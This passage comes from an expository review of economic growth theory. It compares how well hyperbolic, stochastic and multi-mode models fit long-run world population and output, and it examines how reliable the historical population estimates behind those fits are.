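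The two rates of improvement come from the data the model is meant to explain. Hansen and Prescott chose the farm rate to fit English population growth before 1800 and the factory rate to fit growth in industrial countries after the Second World War. They also assumed the demographic transition instead of deriving it. Population growth rises until living standards have doubled, then falls until they are 18 times their original level, and is zero after that. Hansen and Prescott suggest reasons for the fall but leave them to later work. The model does produce the date and speed of the move to factories, as well as a fall in the value of land relative to output. In the United States, farmland was worth 88 percent of a year's output in 1870 and 9 percent in 1990. This is a useful check because they did not choose the parameters to match the fall, but any model in which production moves away from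 land would probably pass it.

Hansen and Prescott's model has no population effect on ideas, yet it still produces a long stagnation, an industrial revolution and a fall in population growth. They call the transition inevitable as long as productivity keeps growing.

Hansen and Prescott's imposed growth rates look much less plausible over longer periods. If factory productivity had always risen by 52 percent per generation, then a thousand years before the first factory became profitable, it would have been about 1/150,000 of the level needed for profit. Because farm technology improves at a constant rate in their model, population also grows at a constant rate, about 0.3 percent a year. Counting back at that rate from Kremer's estimate of 900 million people in 1800 gives about 4 million around AD 1, whereas Kremer estimates 170 million. Hansen and Prescott were trying to match only a few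 centuries of English history, in which a constant rate is a fair approximation. Their model does not explain why population growth accelerated over ten thousand years.

### Different engines, similar histories

Other economists have reached the same broad outline in other ways. Oded Galor and Omer Moav start with two types of parent, one that prefers many children and one that prefers well-educated children. As Collins explains in *A model of the quantity-quality trade-off*, the families that value education raise the general level of schooling, which speeds up technology and raises the return on education further. Eventually the other families start to educate their children too, and growth takes off. A change in the mix of parents drives the process. In *Economic growth and evolution*, Collins doubts some of the assumptions but is impressed that technology, population and income all follow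 a path like that of the last few thousand years.

In a model by Robert Lucas, growth does not take off until the return on education rises for a reason outside the model. Jones thinks this could be historically accurate despite being a theoretical weakness, if property rights and organised science were new developments rather than the automatic result of earlier growth.

These models disagree about what would have happened if population had been smaller and everything else the same. In Galor and Weil's main version, the take-off would have come later. In the variant where advanced technology is enough to make schooling worthwhile, and in Hansen and Prescott's model, invention would have continued at the same pace. We can't tell which is right from world history alone, because population, technology, schooling and the rewards for invention all rose in the same few centuries. An economist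 can usually choose parameters that make any one of them the main driver of growth, so a successful simulation shows only that population could have played that role.

The ten-thousand-year acceleration helps somewhat in choosing between the models. In Jones and in Galor and Weil, growth speeds up before the take-off because of population's effect on ideas. Hansen and Prescott's model has no such acceleration, but it could produce one if farm technology improved at a rising rate. The model already takes that rate from outside, so the change would add another unexplained assumption. It is sensible to prefer the population loop as the simpler explanation, but the data have not ruled out the other one.

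### Testing the parts separately

Galor and Weil argue that having to explain the whole process with a single model should lead to better testable predictions. A model that covers both stagnation and small families has to specify how parents, schools and technology affect one another, and economists can check those relationships in places and periods that the simulation was not built to match. Ashraf and Galor checked the Malthusian part this way by comparing countries before 1500. Galor (2012), in *Fertility and Growth*, similarly examines the fall in births by comparing the testable implications of several proposed causes.

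The most distinctive claim in Galor and Weil's model is that faster technological change leads parents to have fewer and better-educated children. Madsen and Strulik tested this claim in *Testing unified growth theory* (2020), using data from 21 mostly rich countries between 1750 and 2000. They measured technological progress by, for example, patents per person and investment in machinery. Faster progress went with more education and lower fertility, even after allowing for differences in income, death rates and the gap between men's and women's wages. They estimate that a 10 percent increase in school enrolment lowers fertility by 3 to 4 percent.

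Cause and effect could run the other way, since parents with fewer children can afford to keep them in school longer. The version published in 2023 therefore also uses influences that should come from outside the family, including patents in other countries, years of compulsory schooling and the minimum working age, and the results held up. The use of the minimum working age is open to question, because a law that keeps children out of work also takes away their earnings, and that alone might lead parents to have fewer children.

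The finding supports Galor and Weil's account of small families over one in which births fall only because people are richer. It doesn't show why technology sped up, because parents would have had the same reason to send their children to school whether the new machines came from a larger population, better rewards for inventors or luck. To find out whether population was the cause, economists need to compare societies whose populations differed for reasons unrelated to how inventive their people were.

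## Statistical fits to world population and output

World totals can't provide that comparison, because there is only one world, but they can show whether growth rose with size as the equations require. Economists and physicists who have fitted different formulas to the totals disagree about whether growth sped up smoothly over ten thousand years or jumped a few times.

### Kremer's regression

Kremer divided his list of population estimates into 37 periods, running from a million BC to 1990. For each period he compared the population at the start with the average growth rate until the next date. The straight line that fits the 37 points best is

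growth rate (percent a year) = 0.524 × population (billions) − 0.002

Each additional billion people was therefore associated with about half a percentage point of extra growth. The slope would be zero if technology had improved at a constant rate regardless of population. Kremer could firmly reject that possibility because the slope is twenty times its standard error of 0.026, which measures how far chance could plausibly have shifted the estimate. The constant of −0.002 is too small to distinguish from zero, as his simple model requires. The line accounts for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates (R-squared of 0.92).

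Nearly all of that variation is modern. Population grew by less than 0.2 percent a year in every period before 1500 but by about 2 percent a year after 1950, so the last few points largely determine the slope. Kremer's first regression also gives a decade the same weight as a period of 275,000 years. Chance events average out over long periods, so he ran it again, giving longer periods more weight. The slope hardly changed, at 0.504, but R-squared fell to 0.62.

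Under this rule, population reaches infinity after 1 divided by its initial growth rate, or 1/(0.00524 × p) years, where p is the starting population in billions. If the line described history exactly, the calculated date of infinite population would be the same for every starting year, so comparing the dates from different starting years shows where the line fits.

| Starting date | Population (millions) | Years to infinity | Date of infinity |
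|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 47,700 | about AD 37,700 |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 3,820 | about 2820 |
| 200 BC | 150 | 1,270 | about 1070 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 1,123 | 1124 |
| 1000 | 265 | 720 | 1720 |
| 1500 | 425 | 449 | 1949 |
| 1700 | 610 | 313 | 2013 |
| 1800 | 900 | 212 | 2012 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 117 | 2017 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 63 | 2023 |

The date at which Kremer's line predicts infinite population barely changes from 1700 to 1960, so the line describes that period well, but it changes a lot before then. The predicted date keeps getting earlier until 200 BC, because population was growing faster than the line implies (about five times faster in the centuries after 1000 BC). It then gets later for more than 1,800 years, because population was growing more slowly than the line implies. For example, the date predicted from the population of AD 1 is in the twelfth century.

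If every period counts equally, a constant growth rate of 0.06 percent a year fits the 21 periods before 1500 better than Kremer's line does, with a total squared error about 40 percent lower. More than half of the line's error comes from the two periods that contain the Mongol invasions and the Black Death, and without them the line fits slightly better than the constant. The constant also fits badly before 10,000 BC, when population grew by less than 0.001 percent a year. The early figures therefore show that farming populations grew faster than the foragers before them, but they don't clearly show that growth kept speeding up once people were farming.

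Kremer himself checked whether a single line fits every period. The errors in neighbouring periods tend to have the same sign, whereas they would be unrelated if a single line were right. He suggests that the relationship may have changed around 200 BC, where the drift in the table reverses. When he weights all periods equally, he finds faster growth before that date than a single line allows, and offers the settlement of new land and biological evolution as possible reasons. He finds no change when he gives longer periods more weight. He also finds no sign of a change in 1800 in the full data, but one appears when he ends the data in 1960, and he thinks research may well have become more productive with the Industrial Revolution.

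He also tested whether the industrial era alone produces the result by starting with the earliest periods and adding later ones one at a time. When longer periods get more weight, the link between population and growth is statistically significant in every sample that ends after 4000 BC. With equal weights, it loses significance in samples that end during several centuries of Roman decline, in the aftermath of the Mongol invasions and the Black Death, or between 1600 and 1650, when the Thirty Years' War and the fall of the Ming dynasty coincided. However, all these samples begin a million years ago, so the contrast between foragers and farmers could make the link significant by itself.

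Other compilers' population figures give slopes of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.82, the last from only five periods. When Kremer used eleven periods of about 200 years each, the slope doubled to 1.11. He expected an increase, because if growth speeds up during a long period, the average rate is higher than the rate at the start.

Kremer estimated the scale exponent B, instead of assuming it is 1, by fitting a curve in which growth depends on a power of population. He obtained values between 0.91 and 1.43, depending on how he weighted the periods and whether he included the two after 1970. He warns against relying on these figures because quite different exponents fit almost equally well.

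Kremer also tried replacing population with the calendar year, which explained almost none of the variation in growth. But an exponential function of the year can explain growth so well that population adds no explanatory power. Kremer replies that few obvious economic variables grew exponentially over this period. Still, his regression can't rule out some other cause that grew stronger over time.

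### Roodman's model of random shocks

A plague early in a century leaves fewer people to invent things in the following decades, so it lowers growth for the rest of the century too. Kremer's method starts each period from the actual population, so the effect of a plague does carry over from one period to the next. Within a period, however, it only adds a single random error to a smooth formula, and so ignores how an early shock changes growth later in the same period. As a result, its assumptions about ten-year periods don't agree with its assumptions about hundred-year ones. Roodman replaced it with an equation in which shocks happen all the time and affect everything that follows:

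dY/Y = (s × Y^B + δ) dt + σ × Y^(B/2) dW

Here Y is gross world product and dY/Y is its percentage change over a very short time dt. The number s sets how strongly output feeds back into growth, and δ (delta) allows for a steady loss, such as equipment wearing out. The last term adds random shocks. Each shock dW is independent of earlier ones, and σ (sigma) sets their size. Without the shocks and δ, the equation is the ordinary hyperbolic rule.

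Shocks change Y, which affects later growth, so good luck in one century speeds up growth in the next. The equation can be simulated thousands of times from the same starting point, with a different history each time. In Roodman's example, the wheel might be invented a thousand years early in one history and never in another.

To compare the two methods, Roodman simulated 10,000 histories with a known B of 0.55 and estimated B from each with both methods. The new method's estimates were typically off by 0.05, and Kremer's by 0.14. This shows that the new method is more precise if Roodman's equation is right, since that equation generated the simulated data.

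Roodman used 35 observations of GWP from 10,000 BC to 2019 and estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, doubling GWP raises its growth rate by a little under half. A value below 1 makes sense for output. GWP grew by about 0.005 percent a year after 10,000 BC and is now 46,000 times as large. If its growth rate had risen in proportion to its size, as B = 1 implies, the world economy would now be growing by more than 200 percent a year.

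Roodman's estimate of B depends partly on how often recent output is sampled. It is 0.55 with one observation per decade after 1950 and 0.43 with annual observations. The annual estimate may be lower because output tends to return to its trend after booms and recessions, which looks like slower growth at higher output. If the series starts a million years ago, the estimates rise to 0.63 and 0.52. Changing the ancient figures by the full width of their stated uncertainty has a smaller effect, moving the 0.55 estimate to 0.49 or 0.62. For population, B is 0.56, about half Kremer's value. An exponential model, in which B is zero, fits all of these series far worse.

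Income per person is harder to fit. It rose so suddenly that Roodman estimates B at 1.7, but with that value, income reaches infinity before 6600 BC in more than half of the simulated histories.

Most of the observed GWP values lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories, partly because Roodman chose the equation's four parameters to fit these same observations. A harder test uses the equation and GWP at each date to predict a range of values for the next date. Whether the actual value lands high or low in that range should be unrelated to where the previous one landed. The equation fails this test (p = 0.007, meaning that chance alone would produce so strong a pattern less than once in a hundred times). The next table shows the pattern, using Roodman's estimates and data.

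| Period | Growth per year from the equation, at the start | Actual average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 0.016% | 0.005% |
| 1000–500 BC | 0.08% | 0.14% |
| AD 1–1000 | 0.16% | 0.04% |
| 1500–1600 | 0.32% | 0.25% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1960–1970 | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.5% |

The world economy grew much more slowly in the first millennium than the equation implies, much faster from the nineteenth century to about 1970, and more slowly again in recent decades. Roodman also fitted the equation only to data up to 1700, and that fit gave about a one-in-ten chance of output as high as it was in 1820. That result alone would be a weak objection, because one-in-ten events are common. The long runs of errors in the same direction are more serious, because independent shocks should not produce them.

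The equation also does not explain the preceding million years well. When it is fitted to the whole span, with annual data after 1950, it gives a population starting in a million BC only about a 2 percent chance of ever taking off. Roodman notes that nobody would be studying this history if population had not taken off, but also says the model is surely incomplete. Because it has only one variable, it has no Malthusian link to hold income steady while population catches up.

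### Hanson's separate growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson proposed that growth was roughly constant most of the time and jumped on a few occasions. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, revised in 2000, describes world output since two million BC as a sum of parts that each double at their own fixed rate:

output = a₁ × 2^(t/T₁) + a₂ × 2^(t/T₂) + …

Each T is a doubling time, and each a sets that part's initial size. The growth rate of the total is the average of the parts' growth rates, weighted by their size. A fast-growing part has little visible effect while it is small, but it eventually outgrows the rest, so the total's growth rate rises even though each part's stays constant. Hanson found that four parts fit well.

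| Growth mode | Doubling time | Largest part from |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| (no clear interpretation) | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

The average error is 1.8 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbola. But the 58-year mode corresponds to nothing obvious in history. Hanson thinks it appears only because the change from farming to industry was slower than a simple sum allows. He prefers a second version, which has an extra parameter for how abrupt each transition is. Three modes are then enough, with doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years, and the average error is 1.7 percent. In this version, the switch to farming is sharp and the switch to industry is very gradual. The world economy has never doubled in anything like 6.3 years, but Hanson gets that figure because the whole modern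 period is part of an unfinished transition in the fit.

Taken literally, the sum of exponentials is hard to believe. If the industrial part of the economy had always doubled every 15 years, it would have doubled 127 times between AD 1 and 1903. In AD 1 it would therefore have been about 10^38 times smaller than in 1903, far less than one person's output. Roodman similarly objects that the model implies every later revolution had already begun among our ape-like ancestors. Hanson offers a more plausible reading, in which a new mode is impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, or in which a larger economy has more chances to discover one. This reading keeps an important part of the population-driven theory, because more people would still bring the next acceleration sooner, even if the growth rate stayed constant between accelerations.

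### Recent refits by physicists

Physicists have recently reanalyzed the population figures and found less early acceleration than Kremer did. According to Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, population grew exponentially from 10,000 to 3000 BC, doubling about every 1,900 years. Growth then sped up mildly until about 1700 and became hyperbolic only after that.

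Yakovenko's growth equation has the same form as Kremer's regression, a constant plus a term proportional to population, so the two are easy to compare.

| Fit | Constant (percent a year) | Added growth per billion people (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Yakovenko, before 1700 | 0.036 | 0.09 |
| Yakovenko, 1700–2000 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Kremer, all periods | −0.002 | 0.52 |

In the early fit, the constant matters more than population until around 1190, when there are 390 million people. Growth before 1700 therefore depends only weakly on population. The two curves cross in 1693, when growth becomes about four times as fast. If the earlier pattern had continued, there would now be about 800 million people instead of 8 billion. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and the massive use of fossil fuels. The timing is a problem for this explanation, because coal mattered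 little to the world economy before the nineteenth century.

In *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025) calculate the population growth rate at each date instead of choosing a curve in advance. In hyperbolic growth, 1 divided by the growth rate falls in a straight line over time, so they look for straight stretches and find one covering the first 290 years of the industrial era. Over the first nine thousand years, they find two periods of exponential growth, with growth about 4.5 times as fast after 5500 BC as before. Population then stays near 200 million for some 500 years in Roman times, and grows at an increasing rate after about AD 500.

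*Verhulst Equation and the Universal Pattern for the Global Population Growth* (2024) dates the early jump to around 4700 BC, the same date Hanson gives for the rise of farming. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because compilers of ancient population figures have largely copied and adjusted one another's numbers.

Anyone who divides history into enough periods can fit each of them well. In an extreme case, *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model* (Zaccone and Trachenko, 2025) describes all twelve thousand years with a single equation, in which the growth rate is proportional to e^(K × population). Growth speeds up with population when K is positive and slows down when K is negative. But K has to change from one period to another. It is 0.062 from the Industrial Revolution to the Second World War, 0.072 from 1929 to 1978, and −0.032 since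 1970. An equation with such an adjustable main parameter can match almost any history, so its fit is little evidence that growth followed a single law.

### Garfinkel, Roodman and Christiano

The sharpest debate about these fits began with Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), which found very little support for the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the world economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. Growth clearly increased in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel argued that a one-off transition explains this at least as well as a trend thousands of years old. Using population figures up to 1700, Garfinkel estimated that B was between about −0.2 and 0.5, which includes exponential growth (B = 0) but excludes strict proportionality (B = 1).

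Roodman replied, correctly, that the important question is whether B is above 0, not whether it is 1. Growth accelerates with any positive B, so evidence against a B of 1 counts against Kremer's estimate but not against acceleration in general. Garfinkel's range stops just short of Roodman's estimate for population, but it also includes zero. Roodman's estimate is much narrower, but it uses data up to 2019 and so gets a good deal of its precision from the centuries after 1700. He and Garfinkel disagree about whether those centuries continued an older trend.

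They also disagree about how to compare a simple model with a more flexible one. In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that three joined exponentials have many more adjustable parameters than a hyperbola, so they should fit better even if they are wrong. The flexible model's prior probability has to be spread over all the possible growth rates and dates of change, which leaves little for any particular combination. Christiano had also fitted joined exponentials to simulated histories in which growth accelerated smoothly but with random shocks. The joins often looked convincing, even though the simulations contained no jumps.

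The size of the penalty for extra parameters depends on how the errors behave. Hanson's model has eight adjustable parameters and a hyperbola has at most three. With 54 observations, as in Hanson's data, a widely used formula called the Bayesian information criterion penalizes each extra parameter by about 4 points, or about 20 for the five extra ones. Cutting the typical error from 10 percent to 1.8 percent improves the score by roughly 185, so the formula strongly favors Hanson's model. But it assumes that the 54 errors are independent, and they are not. If a plague leaves the world economy 10 percent below the curve, it will probably still be below the curve a century later. When shocks last, output is expected to drift away from a smooth trend, so Hanson's closer fit may consist largely of matching the effects of chance events. A fair comparison would include the same kind of lasting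 shocks in both models.

Garfinkel did not think simplicity should decide the matter in any case. Foragers, farmers and industrial workers lived in such different economies that one equation with fixed parameters would be unlikely to describe them all. Modern countries also grow at very different rates for reasons that have little to do with population, and some have grown rapidly after removing an obstacle such as bad government. Christiano answered that many differences are a reason to expect gradual change, unless something made them all arise together. Economic historians have accounts of how some of these changes set off others, but Garfinkel admitted that none is fully satisfying.

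The easiest version of the jump theory to test, a single step around 1800, fits the data poorly. In Kremer's list, population grew by 0.25 percent a year in the century after 1500, 0.33 percent after 1700, 0.58 percent after 1800, 0.83 percent after 1900 and 2.0 percent after 1960. Despite setbacks, the growth rate rose for three centuries before 1800 and for another century and a half afterwards. Christiano made the same objection to a version with three constant growth rates, which fits the period after 1500 very poorly.

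Garfinkel proposes a transition that took several centuries, helped along by accidents such as the arrival of American maize and potatoes in Europe and Asia. This is consistent with the gradual rise, but Garfinkel does not say what shape such a transition should have, so hardly any pattern of growth after 1500 could be evidence against it. Roodman made a related complaint about the whole debate, that unless people state how large the errors should be and how they are related to each other, any curve can be said to fit because any gap between it and the data can be attributed to error. Roodman nevertheless accepts that growth may well have accelerated in episodes.

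### One exponent or two

The fits rule out a constant growth rate over the last ten thousand years and show that population growth was close to hyperbolic between about 1700 and 1960. They would show that this was the end of a much older trend only if the earlier figures had a similar exponent.

Population figures for three dates are enough to calculate the exponent B, because only one value of B gives a smooth curve through all three. B is about 0.26 with Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC, AD 1 and 1600 (4, 170 and 545 million people). It is almost exactly 1 with his figures for 1650, 1800 and 1960 (545, 900 and 3,019 million). Roodman's 0.56 for population falls between the two, as an average would. Plagues and wars could have held the earlier value down by chance. Growth may also have come to depend more strongly on population in the seventeenth or eighteenth century, as Yakovenko's fit implies,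 in which case no single exponent describes the whole record.

The exponent B before 1600 depends heavily on one number, the population in AD 1. If that population was 250 million instead of 170 million, B falls to about 0.07. If it was 300 million, the middle of the range given by the demographer John Durand, population grew more slowly in the sixteen centuries after AD 1 than in the ten thousand years before, and B is below zero.

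## The quality of the figures for growth before 1800

The early exponent depends on a figure of 170 million people for AD 1, which comes from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). McEvedy was a psychiatrist who also wrote historical atlases for general readers. He and Jones were open about how little they knew. "We haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky," they wrote. "Well, not often." Guinnane (2021) notes in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* that they printed totals for Germany before the late Middle Ages, though they found almost no data, and for the Maghreb before the nineteenth century, though they found nothing to calculate from.

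Most later series of world population or output draw on this atlas. They include series by the economic historian Angus Maddison and the economist Bradford De Long, and HYDE, a database that climate modellers use.

| Series | Population before 1500 | Income per person before 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Kremer, 1993 | The atlas; Edward Deevey's figures before 10,000 BC | None |
| De Long, 1998 | Kremer's figures | Calculated from population growth |
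| Maddison, 2001 | Mostly the atlas, from AD 1 | Maddison's own estimates, from AD 1 |
| HYDE 3.2, 2017 | Almost the same as the atlas | None |
| Roodman, 2020 | The atlas; Deevey's figures before 10,000 BC | Maddison's estimates, $400 in 10,000 BC, and interpolation |

Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, compared six population datasets and concluded that very few, if any, are independent. McEvedy and Jones themselves relied heavily on work from the 1940s. Published world totals rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but mostly because the compilers drew on one another's work. So Kremer's finding that growth also rises with population in other compilers' figures is weaker support than it seems.

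The oldest figures rest on the least evidence. According to Kremer, the atlas's estimates after 200 BC draw mainly on historical sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses, and the earlier ones on archaeology and anthropology. Garfinkel traced the earlier ones for *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* and found that all of Kremer's figures between 10,000 and 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades before. Seven of Kremer's 37 periods begin in that span. His figures for 4000, 3000, 2000 and 1000 BC are 7, 14, 27 and 50 million, so population roughly doubles every thousand years. It looks as if somebody filled a gap by assuming a constant growth rate.

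For dates before 10,000 BC, Kremer and Roodman use three numbers that Deevey published in *Scientific American* in 1960, beginning with 125,000 people a million years ago. Hanson dismissed them as "forty year old speculations", but the alternatives may be no better. Roodman checked a 1984 estimate of half a million people and found that multiplying its assumed land area by its assumed density gives 9.65 million. McEvedy and Jones based their figures for this period partly on how densely gorillas live today.

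### How economists filled in income

Calculating gross world product requires figures for income per person as well as population. Maddison's world averages, in 1990 dollars, are $467 for AD 1, $453 for 1000 and $566 for 1500. Roodman added a subsistence figure of $400 for 10,000 BC and filled the gaps between estimates by assuming that income per person rose and fell with population. In his series, average income therefore falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, although survivors of the Black Death in Europe probably became richer.

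Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, world income per person was about $1,165 higher for each extra percentage point of population growth. De Long estimated earlier incomes by applying this relationship to Kremer's population growth rates back to a million BC. But he was applying a relationship from a period when the world was escaping the Malthusian link to a period when that link was at its strongest. His method gives a large rise in income between AD 1 and 1000 and a small one by 1500, whereas Maddison later estimated a small fall followed by a larger rise. In *Historical economic growth trends*, AI Impacts extrapolated from De Long's series after judging it plausible without studying it in depth.

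These disagreements have a limited effect on the results. When Roodman switched to De Long's figures, with both series ending in 2000, his scale exponent fell from 0.60 to 0.52. Estimated income per person rose by only about 40 percent between 10,000 BC and 1500, while estimated population rose more than a hundredfold, so the accuracy of the early GWP figures depends mainly on the population figures.

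### What an error in AD 1 does to growth rates

HYDE gives error ranges of plus or minus 100 percent for 10,000 BC, 75 percent for AD 1, 25 percent for 1700 and 5 percent for 1900. It doesn't give the probability that the true figure falls within them.

A much smaller error in the population figure for AD 1 is enough to reverse the early trend in growth rates. On Kremer's figures, population rose 42-fold in the ten thousand years before AD 1, from 4 million to 170 million, or 0.037 percent a year. It then rose 2.5-fold to 425 million by 1500, or 0.061 percent a year. The table keeps the first and last figures and changes the AD 1 figure by a factor of 1.5.

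| Population in AD 1 | Growth per year, 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Growth per year, AD 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.033% | 0.088% |
| 170 million | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| 255 million | 0.042% | 0.034% |

With HYDE's lowest figure for the population in AD 1, growth was more than two and a half times as fast after that date as before it. With the highest figure, growth slowed by almost a fifth. The rates before and after are equal if about 230 million people were alive in AD 1, which is well inside HYDE's range.

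The figure for 10,000 BC matters much less, because any error in it is spread over ten thousand years of growth. Doubling it to 8 million lowers the first growth rate only from 0.037 to 0.031 percent a year. The finding that growth accelerated in modern times is also much less sensitive to errors. If the population in 1700 was 25 percent higher than Kremer's figure and his other figures are right, growth still rose from 0.29 percent a year in the two centuries before 1700 to 0.38 percent in the two centuries after.

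Christiano accepted much of this in a comment on Garfinkel's essay, and thought the error in the estimate for AD 1 could easily be larger than a factor of 1.5. But he did not conclude that growth came in jumps. Growth between AD 1 and 1500 was faster than before AD 1 but slower than a smooth hyperbola implies. Discarding those centuries therefore removes evidence both for and against smooth acceleration, and does not affect his argument from simplicity.

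### Errors that follow a theory

Kremer argued that random errors in the population estimates would make his result harder to find. Suppose 200 million people were alive at some date but the compiler recorded 170 million. Population would then seem to grow unusually fast until the next date, so the error would pair a low population with high growth, the opposite of what Kremer's theory predicts. He also considered whether the compilers' own theory had shaped their estimates. As far as he could tell, McEvedy and Jones thought that population jumped after major inventions and then levelled off, which was not his model. If they had filled gaps by assuming constant growth, that would also have made his result harder to find.

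Guinnane's account of how McEvedy and Jones worked makes this less reassuring. Their total for AD 1 is the most influential number in the early record, and it is about 100 million below the usual figure for 1000. They defended it partly on the ground that it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that everyone agreed described population growth. The alternatives were totals of 250 or 300 million, which would mean that population hardly grew in the next thousand years. Compared with those, the lower figure makes the early record look more like acceleration, although a strictly exponential curve would count against Kremer.

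McEvedy and Jones also often inferred a country's population from the kind of economy they thought it had. For early Poland, they relied on general ideas about likely population densities. The Malthusian link between technology and population lets Kremer use population as a measure of technology. If McEvedy and Jones assumed that link in their estimates, the Malthusian half of the theory was built into the data used to test it. Ashraf and Galor's comparison of countries before 1500 uses the same atlas, so it has the same weakness.

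The figures for different countries are also not independent. Guinnane found that McEvedy and Jones gave 35 percent of countries the same growth between AD 1 and 1000. They also gave Afghanistan half the population of Iran at every date before 1900. Averaging over many countries can't remove an error that the compilers copied from one country to the next.

Roodman's exponent stayed between 0.49 and 0.62 when he shifted all the early figures down or up, but this stability is little evidence of whether growth was speeding up before 1500. The upward shift multiplies output by about 2.7 in 10,000 BC, 2.1 in AD 1 and 1.4 in 1500. This cuts growth between AD 1 and 1500 from roughly 0.074 to 0.045 percent a year, not much above the 0.037 percent of the previous ten thousand years. The early acceleration nearly disappears, yet the exponent rises, because ancient economies now look larger and the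 modern rise in growth takes place over a smaller range of output. The exponent mostly reflects the contrast between the ancient world and the last few centuries, so its stability is good evidence that this contrast is real.

### Radiocarbon counts

Archaeologists can date charcoal, seeds and bone by the radioactive carbon left in them. More people leave more waste, so the number of dated samples from each century gives a rough index of population that is independent of McEvedy and Jones's estimates. According to *p3k14c, a synthetic global database of archaeological radiocarbon dates*, waste increases less than proportionally with population, so the index rises more slowly than population does.

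The counts are also biased, partly because older material is more likely to have perished. This makes early populations look too small and later growth too fast. *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* notes that correcting for this lowers growth rates measured over thousands of years. *Probabilistic Reconstruction of Paleodemographic Signals* (2023) points out that excavators also don't choose samples at random. They date what interests them and what they can afford to send to a laboratory.

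*Non-parametric calibration of multiple related radiocarbon determinations and their calendar age summarisation* (2021) describes a test on a population whose history is fairly well known. The Basin of Mexico had about 1.2 million people in 1520, before European diseases reduced them to about 170,000 by 1640. Researchers generated 100 radiocarbon dates from this history and tried to reconstruct it from the dates. Neither the usual method of adding up the dates nor a newer one recovered the rise and collapse. The paper calls the example somewhat pathological, so the methods may work better for other places and periods, but nothing in the usual method's results showed that it had failed.

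Skeletons provide some independent support. When a population grows, a larger share of its dead are young. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* compared this share with radiocarbon counts. The skeletons show no growth among European foragers, about 720 years of growth after farming arrived, and then nearly a thousand years of stability.

Radiocarbon studies elsewhere also find bursts. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* finds that population in the central Mediterranean rose sharply when farming began around 6100 BC and peaked about 600 years later. In Kyushu, in southern Japan, *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* dates a marked shift in growth to about a century after the first rice farming. But growth did not always require farming. *A model of long-term population growth* summarises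 three decades of such work as showing long periods of roughly exponential growth on nearly every continent, among foragers as well as farmers, with declines and plateaus in between.

The best radiocarbon evidence for Kremer's mechanism comes from Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2024), in *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations*. They chose the eight world regions where they suspected the least bias in what archaeologists had dated. Each region had a major population expansion, centred, for example, on about 8500 BC in the Middle East, 4400 BC in Europe, 3750 BC in East Asia and 350 BC in Australia. During these expansions, growth rates rose with population, as they did in Europe after 1650.

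This is acceleration within an episode, which is a weaker finding than acceleration over ten thousand years. Lima and colleagues selected periods in which population took off, and growth has to rise at the start of any take-off from a plateau. In their equation, growth rises with population only up to a point, then falls as people compete for resources. Each region had between five and ten separate waves of expansion.

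On balance, the radiocarbon counts fit regional bursts better than a smooth rise, but they don't favour a single late break. Regions that took off at different dates could still add up to a gradual acceleration for the world as a whole. Garfinkel thought there was about a one-in-three chance that radiocarbon data are almost useless for settling the question. Christiano trusted the data even less, because changes in how people live also affect the remains they leave behind.

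### Chinese population records

China has the best early population records. Newberry reports that Durand graded one set of historical estimates from A to D, and that only China's got better than a C for the period before 1750. Most of the others got a D, which meant that the compiler had assumed a growth rate.

Kremer ran his regression separately for China, Europe and India, using the atlas's figures from 200 BC to 1975. Growth rose with population in all three. In China the link was already statistically significant in data ending in 1750, before industry could have affected it. But population explains only 30 percent of the variation in China's growth rate, compared with 55 percent in Europe's and 78 percent in India's. The theory therefore fits China worst, even though China has the best records. One likely reason is that Chinese officials recorded disasters, which compilers usually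 smooth over when they have to guess. China's population fell from 115 million to 86 million in the century of the Mongol conquests, and from 160 million to 140 million when the Ming dynasty collapsed.

The Chinese figures somewhat favour a gradual rise, but they don't rule out a late break. A series that ends in 1750 includes the early modern centuries, when American crops were spreading, and growth in those centuries could account for much of the trend. The historian Kent Deng also argues that McEvedy and Jones ignored sources from which they could have reconstructed China's population properly. Even good records have limits, though. Garfinkel recalls that in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time still differed by up to 15 percent.

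### English wages and productivity

For England, economists can estimate productivity from wages, without having to infer it from the number of people. Bouscasse and colleagues used the daily pay of unskilled building workers, adjusted for prices, together with population figures from 1250 to 1870. Their simplest version is

log wage = constant + log productivity − α × log population

The estimate of α comes from the Black Death, which reduced the number of workers suddenly and for reasons unrelated to the economy. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gives a value of 0.70, so a 10 percent fall in population raises wages by about 7 percent. Once α is known, any change in wages that population doesn't explain counts as a change in productivity.

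The existing population series for England before 1540 relied on assumptions about productivity, so Bouscasse and colleagues rejected it and went back to the underlying village and manor records. Users of the world totals can't take this precaution, because most countries have no such records.

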